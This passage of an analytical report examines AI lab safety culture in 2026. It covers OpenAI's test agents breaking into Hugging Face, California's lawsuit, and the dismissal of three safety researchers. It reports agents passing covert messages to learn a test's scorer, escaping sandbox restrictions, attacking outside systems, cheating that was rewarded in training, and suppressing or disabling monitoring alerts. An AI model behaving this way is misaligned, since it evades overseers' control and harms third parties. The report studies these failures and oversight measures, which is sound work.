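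Coxon's resignation may not explain this, because both executives had held similar views before he resigned. Amodei had signed the July statement. On the day it appeared, Altman had said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and the next day he told reporters that he had discussed the need for this with White House officials. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon left. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its models had broken into real systems during tests.

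Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or made silence more embarrassing. Dated drafts could show whether he affected its content. The July statement is slightly more likely to have influenced the substance, since Amodei used its vocabulary, but he had also lent it authority by signing it. Wang and her co-authors say that she coined the term "pacing" while at OpenAI, so at least one employee seems to have changed how executives at two companies talked about the problem.

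Zuckerberg did not change his position. In mid-September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a lab can delay a release by itself, but not that it would accept a long delay while a rival overtook it.

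The White House was even less receptive. Associated Press reporter Kaitlyn Huamani noted that the Trump administration was keen to win the race against China and had argued that international rules would hold America back. Two days after Amodei's essay, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that Trump had rejected other guardrails.

The government took one step in the direction the signatories wanted. On 25 September it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments could use that dialogue to design ways of checking each other's labs, but it does not yet provide the "technical and governance tools" that staff had requested. Four days later, six technology companies signed a voluntary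 White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which did not set up a way to pace development across the industry.

The July request was at best partly met in the months that followed. The labs' promises to admit evaluators went beyond it in one respect, because outsiders who can see a lab's work might one day verify a slowdown. Coxon's more demanding proposal, a temporary ban on improving models, had support from some politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a law against models that exceed human capabilities, though his proposal did not bind any lab.

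### Whether to stay

People who warn of catastrophe but keep working at a lab may make it look more responsible than it is, because their presence reassures recruits, customers and politicians that somebody careful is in charge. Outsiders may also conclude that people who say the work could kill everyone, yet keep doing it, don't mean what they say. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and insisted that his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt".

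A researcher can sincerely fear catastrophe and still stay at her lab. If she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if her careful lab remains at the frontier and 12% if it drops out, she can reasonably stay, even though 10% is appalling. Her decision depends on the two-point difference, which nobody can measure and which she has a financial interest in believing. Staff at every lab can make the same calculation in their own employer's favour, but they cannot all be right that their lab is the careful one.

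The case for staying is stronger for safety researchers than for pretraining researchers. A safety researcher can find a dangerous fault, delay a release or tell an outside evaluator where to look, and loses most of that power by resigning. A pretraining researcher who stays mainly helps make the next model more capable. By this reasoning, Coxon had better grounds for leaving his old job than for leaving the safety post he had held for a week. But his thread reached far more people than a new safety researcher could normally influence, so he may have been right about where he would be most useful.

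People can help from outside the labs as well as from inside. Joe Carlsmith, who signed the statement as an Anthropic employee, had spent about seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where he says he had unusual time and freedom to think about AI. Independent evaluators, journalists and regulators need people who understand the labs and do not depend on them for income. They also need informants inside the labs, because a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months.

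Coxon and the colleagues who supported him made each other more effective. He could speak without an employer or valuable Anthropic shares to protect, and they could confirm that people still inside shared his fears. Staff who stay can also act on a warning, for instance by refusing to start a training run until a safety test is finished, but the July signatories had not promised to do that. If several hundred of them refused, a lab would find them much harder to replace than Coxon.

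## The Hugging Face attack and the dispute over OpenAI's safety culture

Two weeks before lab employees published their July statement, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task without a person directing each step. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

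Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Since then, the dispute has been about why staff did not stop the tests earlier. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI's culture, while OpenAI says every major lab has encountered the same problem.

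### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack, according to the company's technical report of 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. In its account of that month, OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone else.

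On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff investigated, traced it to a hacking test, and saw that the agents were using a shared software service to leave one another messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The next day, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and informed its developer. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again by a new method, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

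Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. Both happened in early July. Staff treated the crash as a security breach and repaired the damage quickly, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise at the time that the agents had built a message board, or understand why their communication mattered. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the messages, but the information had not reached those leaders.

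OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate further, and on 20 July they found the connection, told Hugging Face and began shutting down the test. Five days later the company halted all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack.

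OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the agents sooner. These models write out their reasoning as they work, and the company had long monitored that reasoning for signs of deception or sabotage. But it had focused on models its staff used for coding and paid much less attention to models in research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it after studying how these agents behaved. Even so, OpenAI's lapse is harder to excuse than if it had still needed to invent the safeguard.

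METR's investigation does not settle whether staff handled the warnings well. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says it pointed out any important removals, but also that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its editing decisions.

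Almost everything the public knows about who saw what comes from OpenAI. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months. The questions The Decoder lists are about models, training and safeguards. Anyone investigating the safety culture would also need to ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue on 27 June and whom they told.

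### The case that culture was to blame

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He accuses the company of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, so the left-hand column below contains unproven allegations. OpenAI's own statements support some of them at least in part:

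| What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack | Some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" |
| It failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework | It had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding, less on research tests |
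| It learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack | Its own alert on 19 July led it to the connection, and it then informed Hugging Face |
| It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI gave the state this figure, according to the complaint |
| It obstructed the state's investigation | It has cooperated constructively and will continue to do so |

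The allegation about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety policy, comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke a written commitment, which would be more serious than the one-week test of GPT-4o in 2024, when it may have departed only from usual professional practice.

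NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI acknowledged it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If those researchers asked for the monitoring before July, someone refused or delayed it, and the reason would be better evidence about OpenAI's culture than the attack is. The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Internal messages could support or undermine both points, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain them.

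CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The 80 are cases in which OpenAI said it had lost control of agents. IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, so the figure does not show that there were 80 attacks on that scale. The total also depends on how a lab defines an incident, since one that counts every unauthorised visit to a website will report far more cases than one that counts only break-ins. But NPR notes that the number is higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly, which supports Bonta's complaint about openness.

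Less public evidence supports Bonta's claim that OpenAI put growth first. The model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch depended directly on testing it. Nobody has published a message in which a manager refused to stop a test because of a deadline or a rival. OpenAI did restart the tests two days after finding a serious intrusion, which suggests it was in a hurry, but staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about and may have believed that was enough.

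The advice of 27 June also has an innocent explanation. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the on-call staff could easily have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. They may also have thought that the agents could not get out. Culture could still have contributed to the attack, because the staff seem to have assumed that a test should continue unless someone could show it was dangerous. People can share that assumption without caring about growth, so Bonta could be right about the role of OpenAI's culture even if he is wrong about the motive behind it.

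### Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson, who led the safety reports that OpenAI publishes when it launches a model, resigned in October and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argues that a company that learns by trial and error guarantees failures, because it needs them to learn, and that this becomes intolerable once a single failure could be catastrophic. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted by Business Today, and he called for safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation.

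Robinson's experience makes him worth listening to on how OpenAI prepared a launch, but he may have known less about research testing, where the July failure happened. Despite the essay's title, he also criticises the whole industry, agreeing with other former staff that the companies building this technology "aren't being nearly careful enough". He thinks people need to look deeper than particular rules or laws.

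OpenAI's leaders have defended a different approach. The Los Angeles Times story *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an article in which Altman and Pachocki compare safeguards for AI with the seat belts, better roads and traffic laws that made cars safe enough for wide use. Much of the disagreement is over this comparison. Countries could learn to make driving safer while people were dying on the roads because no single crash threatened everyone, whereas a reactor operator cannot rely on learning from accidents in this way.

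Robinson's contrast is slightly oversimplified, because aviation and nuclear power also learned from accidents. The attack on Hugging Face could count in favour of trial and error, since nobody reported deaths or injuries, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and promised to spend much more on safeguards. But the events of May, June and early July were less harmful warnings, and OpenAI did not learn enough from them to prevent the attack. A company that relies on learning from small failures has to notice them and tell the right people, and OpenAI's own account shows that it did this badly.

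### Comparable incidents at other labs

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

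NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A harmful software package that one model had published ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's and about three months after some of the tests, so Anthropic also seems to have been slow either to notice or to report what had happened.

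Four civil-society groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), they allege that the companies had collectively been investigating thousands of cases in which models acted without human control. Their examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police, which press reports attributed to an Anthropic model, and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, attributed to OpenAI's agents. No court has tested these allegations either.

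Anthropic is the most useful comparison because it has had such incidents despite having committed employees and a serious attitude to safety. This suggests that those qualities are not enough to prevent them.

Some of the attack's technical causes are common to other labs. Labs reward models for completing tasks, and a model that cheats successfully can earn the same reward. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack had been rewarded for cheating during training, and that cheating had increased as training went on. The hacking test added to the problem because some of its tasks may have been impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Another lab using similar training and the same test could have had the same problem, even if its staff were conscientious.

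Competition may be a shared cause too. If every lab expects its rivals to improve their models quickly, none wants to spend months strengthening its own test environment. Models can then become better at breaking out before anyone has improved the barriers. The signatories of the July statement described this kind of pressure, but no published account shows that it influenced a particular decision about these tests.

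OpenAI's reply answers only part of the case against it, because labs can face the same hazard and respond differently. Suppose agents at two labs escape in the same way. One lab stops its tests after the first alert, while the other continues through two alerts and stops only after its agents have attacked another company. Both labs have faced "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", but their safety norms are very different. Judging OpenAI by this standard would require knowing what warnings Anthropic, Google and Meta received and how soon they acted.

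Comparing the number of incidents would not settle the dispute. If one lab found 80 cases in 40 million test runs and another found 10 in 2 million, the first would have more cases but a lower rate, 2 per million compared with 5. If the second lab detected only half its cases, its true rate would be 10 per million. Labs have not published the figures needed for this calculation, and the lab that searches hardest for incidents may look the worst.

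The labs' cultures may also be more alike than their reputations suggest. Anthropic's staff talk more openly about catastrophe than Meta's leaders do, but both companies are trying to build more capable models before their rivals. Robinson and Coxon each criticised attitudes they thought the industry shared. If they are right, similar incidents at several labs could still have a cultural cause, and it would be unfair to blame OpenAI alone for that culture.

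### Training pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the incidents. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

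A pause is good evidence of a safety norm if the company gave something up to follow a rule it already had, and outsiders were not demanding the pause. The August pauses set both labs back weeks in a race where new models appear every month or two. But OpenAI was in the middle of a public scandal, and a coalition of state attorneys general was demanding more information about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Anthropic had just admitted that its own models had broken into three organisations. Neither company has pointed to an existing rule that required it to stop for that long.

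Anthropic's pause is slightly more telling, because the company stopped some work even though it had reduced its promises to delay in version 3.0 of its safety policy. This could mean that its staff hold themselves to a higher standard than the policy requires, or that carrying on would have been too embarrassing.

After the attack, OpenAI wrote much of its current rule on when to stop a test. It now aims for its monitoring system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts reach someone on call at any hour. If staff who receive such an alert cannot conclusively dismiss it as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the assumption behind the advice of 27 June. Under the new rule, the responders would probably have had to stop that test, because they had confirmed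 that the agents were misusing the shared service.

OpenAI will lose a lot of working time if it keeps to the new rule. Suppose the monitors raise 100 serious alerts a month and only one is genuine. If staff can dismiss 80 of the 99 false alarms in time, they will have to pause work 20 times, 19 of them unnecessarily. Researchers who have lost several days this way may start pressing the people on call to be less strict, and one theory of accidents in other industries describes how organisations come to accept such departures from their rules. How OpenAI applies the rule during a quiet month next year would therefore be more informative than how it behaved in August 2026.

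An early test of the new rules came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September it had announced a much wider pause, covering training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. On this account, staff spotted a breach and stopped the work responsible, as the new rules intended. An Associated Press report that month linked the wider pause to incidents in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer. If that was the main reason, OpenAI was responding at least partly to cases that had just become public.

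OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause lasted six days, ending on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. Early that month OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Bonta noted in his lawsuit. This was a serious weakness because the new rules depend on alerts reaching staff. If OpenAI found and fixed the problem during the pause, the pause was useful, but if it found the problem only after resuming, six days was too short. The order of those events would be strong evidence of whether the company applied its own condition strictly.

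The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a norm influenced what OpenAI did. The company had planned a public release in October but shelved the model after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The engineer in the invented case hoped her lab would do the same and put a fault found in testing ahead of the launch date. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and it is not clear which written threshold, if any, the model had failed. Even so, a company that cared only about growth would have had reason to release the model and play down the test results.

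The record since July therefore consists mostly of rules OpenAI wrote after a failure. OpenAI stopped a training run on 20 September and shelved a release, which are early signs that staff are following the rules. We can't infer much from either about the culture before July, because people often become more careful after a scare.

### What the ratings of safety frameworks measure

In December 2025, seven months before the attack, a group at the nonprofit SaferAI published a comparison of what 12 AI companies promise in safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture.

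Those low culture scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does, and say they checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A lab where any tester can halt a launch would score badly if it had never published the rule. If California is right that OpenAI described continuous monitoring in its framework and did not carry it out, OpenAI would still get credit for the description under this kind of rating.

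Anthropic's results show how a company's documents and conduct can differ. It scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, where the median company scored zero, but its models still broke into three organisations the following year. The ratings were made before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so they don't cover the current version.

The ratings did identify some of the weaknesses that mattered in July. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and Stelling and colleagues called measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, and that it was unclear who had the final say. At OpenAI, the people on call advised on 27 June that a test could continue, and a week later the leaders who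 handled incidents did not understand the situation. A clear rule on who had to stop a test, and when, might have helped.

A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, using only existing practices. The gap was widest in risk governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Risk governance includes internal audits and clear lines of responsibility, which companies in other industries already have, so the difficulty of AI research is a poor excuse for lacking them.

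California's frontier AI law may discourage companies from making firmer promises, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that promises continuous monitoring can be fined for failing to provide it, but its risk of a fine is much lower if it promises only to "consider" monitoring. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, even at a lab whose engineers would accept a strict rule.

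A survey of safety climate would address the dispute between Bonta and OpenAI more directly. Researchers could ask staff at several labs whether they could stop a test without harming their careers, whether they knew whom to tell about a strange result, and what happened the last time someone reported one. An outside body would have to collect the answers anonymously and convince staff that it was safe to answer honestly. That became harder at OpenAI in October, when the company dismissed three safety researchers. According to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

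## OpenAI, October 2026: three safety researchers are dismissed

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its models. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on that investigation. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they worked as the company then expected safety staff to work, and that nobody has told them in writing what they did wrong.

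### The dispute over readable reasoning

A model's chain of thought is its written reasoning, and a model is monitorable if this text reveals enough for people or other software to catch it misbehaving. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that labs should keep their models monitorable. Their co-authors included Wang and leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

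At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why models of the Astra generation had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested whether models behaved as intended, and Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI used to encourage them to draw on the expertise of independent organisations.

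The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies not switch to models that reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

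Korbak was meanwhile arguing for METR to have more access, and told colleagues he was worried that it would see too little. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR had brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' records, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

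On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

### The inquiry and the two accounts of it

Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. Some of those chats were set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

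On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the company's safety committees, and OpenAI replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the reply. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' own posts. The two sides' accounts differ on nearly every point:

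| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The leak | They did not give The Information its story and never shared confidential information outside the company | It suspected them of passing secrets about model design to an outside researcher |
| Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals |
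| Contact with outsiders | Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and Balesni says he kept his managers informed | It supports such work, and many of its researchers do it productively |
| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked for its removal, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |
| The reason given | They heard only spoken explanations and received nothing in writing | A "thorough investigation" found that they had violated "clear policies" |
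| The motive | Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that its models were becoming harder to monitor | The decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" |

The researchers say they had no reason to leak the story because it damaged their effort to get companies to agree on limits. That argument has some force, but someone else with the same aim might have hoped that publicity would pressure OpenAI. Greenblatt also denies being the source of any confidential information in The Information's story.

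Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Both could be true if OpenAI objected to the private channel and not to the collaboration. Korbak also told the Journal that the company had complained about "unsanctioned channels". Similarly, OpenAI may have allowed Balesni to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt without meaning to let him send Greenblatt a document.

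Wang, whose case has little to do with outside evaluators, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. If OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, it presumably objected to what she read or what she did with it. Her explanation accounts for one sensitive message, and the email system's records should show whether there were others.

### What remains unknown

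OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or which rule each of them broke. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, and in its reply to the letter it referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company may therefore have evidence that the researchers have not mentioned or do not know about. They write that they heard rumours that somebody had shared a board-level memo, but that OpenAI never raised the memo with them.

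A dated copy of the rules would help settle the dispute. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as it went. If a rule from before the summer banned using Signal for company business, OpenAI has a strong case that Korbak broke it. If the rule came later, he could not have known he was breaking it. The disappearing messages make it harder to prove either that a secret was shared or that the conversation was harmless.

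It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees. The investigators spoke to more than these three, and Korbak says disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley. Retaliation would seem more likely if colleagues in product teams had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would look much stronger if it had dismissed them too.

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were "not the first to be pushed out" under suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First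 Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. These cases are a reason for suspicion, but they don't establish that OpenAI singles out safety staff. That would require comparing them with dismissals for similar offences elsewhere in the company, which get much less press attention.

### Secrets that matter to safety

A lab has good reasons to guard the design of its models. A rival could copy a technique that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Secrecy can sometimes protect the public too, because news that a less readable model is also more capable could persuade other labs to build one. Since a lab can't check every conversation its staff have, it has to trust them not to share this information.

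Safety researchers often need to discuss information that labs want to keep secret. Whether people can monitor Astra depends partly on how it works inside, which is what OpenAI most wants to hide. Labs can't agree not to build certain models unless their staff can tell each other, at least roughly, what they would be giving up. Outsiders may also notice mistakes that a company's own staff have become used to. Balesni tried to solve the problem by removing secrets from his proposal before sharing it. This is sensible, but an idea can reveal something about a model even when the document doesn't mention the model, and his managers may have judged that risk differently.

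Glaese and Korbak could therefore both have been doing their jobs well when they disagreed about METR's access. The company needed someone to decide between them and tell everyone the result. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In its reply, OpenAI repeated its support for such work and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, but it gave no rules for individual staff.

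Mayer and colleagues' account of trust applies to both sides of the dismissals. OpenAI says it lost confidence in the three researchers, apparently in their integrity. Their former colleagues now have to judge the integrity of OpenAI's leaders but can't see the evidence those leaders acted on.

### How a justified dismissal could still silence people

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI has $3 million in unvested shares. She thinks each conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 1% chance of getting her dismissed for breaking a rule that nobody has explained to her. Each conversation then has an expected cost to her of $30,000 in shares and no personal benefit. If she has 20 in a year, her chance of losing her job is about 18%. She may well decide to have none, or to check with a lawyer before sharing a worrying result, which would delay it.

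She could believe the three deserved to lose their jobs and still make this calculation, because she doesn't know what they did. If OpenAI told her they had sent model designs to an outsider, she could avoid doing that and keep talking about test results. An employer has legal and ethical reasons not to discuss individuals in public, but OpenAI could explain the rule to its staff without saying who broke it.

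The dismissals might also have had a narrower effect. Staff could reasonably conclude that they should keep using the company's own systems and stop using disappearing messages, which would not prevent anyone from raising a concern. OpenAI says that staff hold "often spirited and highly critical" debates about safety every day, that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (July 2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it had rated that published its whistleblowing policy. Such a policy is more useful to someone who wants to report misconduct than to someone who only wants advice from METR about a strange result.

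There is little independent evidence that the dismissals have silenced people. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute and did not name them. Forlini describes continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff, which suggests that at least some of them are still talking. Reports of fear at the company predate the dismissals. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024) reports that several employees endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, though that account comes from Kokotajlo, another former employee critical of the company.

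It is hard to measure whether staff are keeping quiet out of fear, because a fall in reported concerns could also mean that there is less to report. Researchers could compare how often OpenAI's safety staff consulted outside organisations before and after October. They could also survey people at several labs anonymously about whether they knew what they were allowed to discuss. Nobody seems to have published such a survey.

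### What the law protects

The whistleblower protections in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni probably qualify, and Wang may too because she worked on safety cases. A pretraining researcher or a salesperson probably would not, though California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report suspected breaches of the law.

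To make a report under SB 53, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53 itself. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

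METR and Redwood Research are none of these, so SB 53 would not protect an employee's conversation with them, however dangerous the problem. It would protect her if she sent the same information to the attorney general. But a researcher who doesn't yet understand a result usually wants to talk to another expert, and officials may not have the expertise to help her.

Korbak says he spent months warning internally that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. SB 53 did not cover his messages to Greenblatt, but it may have protected these internal warnings if he reasonably thought the problem created a specific and substantial danger. A gradual loss of monitorability may be hard to present as a specific danger, although the Hugging Face attack would help his argument. In a lawsuit, he would first have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have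 to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would protect more people, including current and former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the bill would protect disclosures of a failure to respond to substantial dangers as well as violations of law. This would fill part of the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories had complained about.

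LegisLetter's *S. 1792* says an employee could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her own employer, and could get her job back with double her lost pay if she suffered retaliation. That list doesn't include outside evaluators either. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

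In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects workers, contractors and former staff who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act itself, with a starting date of 2 August 2026. People can report internally or to a public authority, and in some circumstances they can go public, for example if there is an imminent danger or the authorities have not acted on a report. A private conversation with an evaluator doesn't fit any of these routes well, and the directive would probably give little protection to someone employed in San Francisco.

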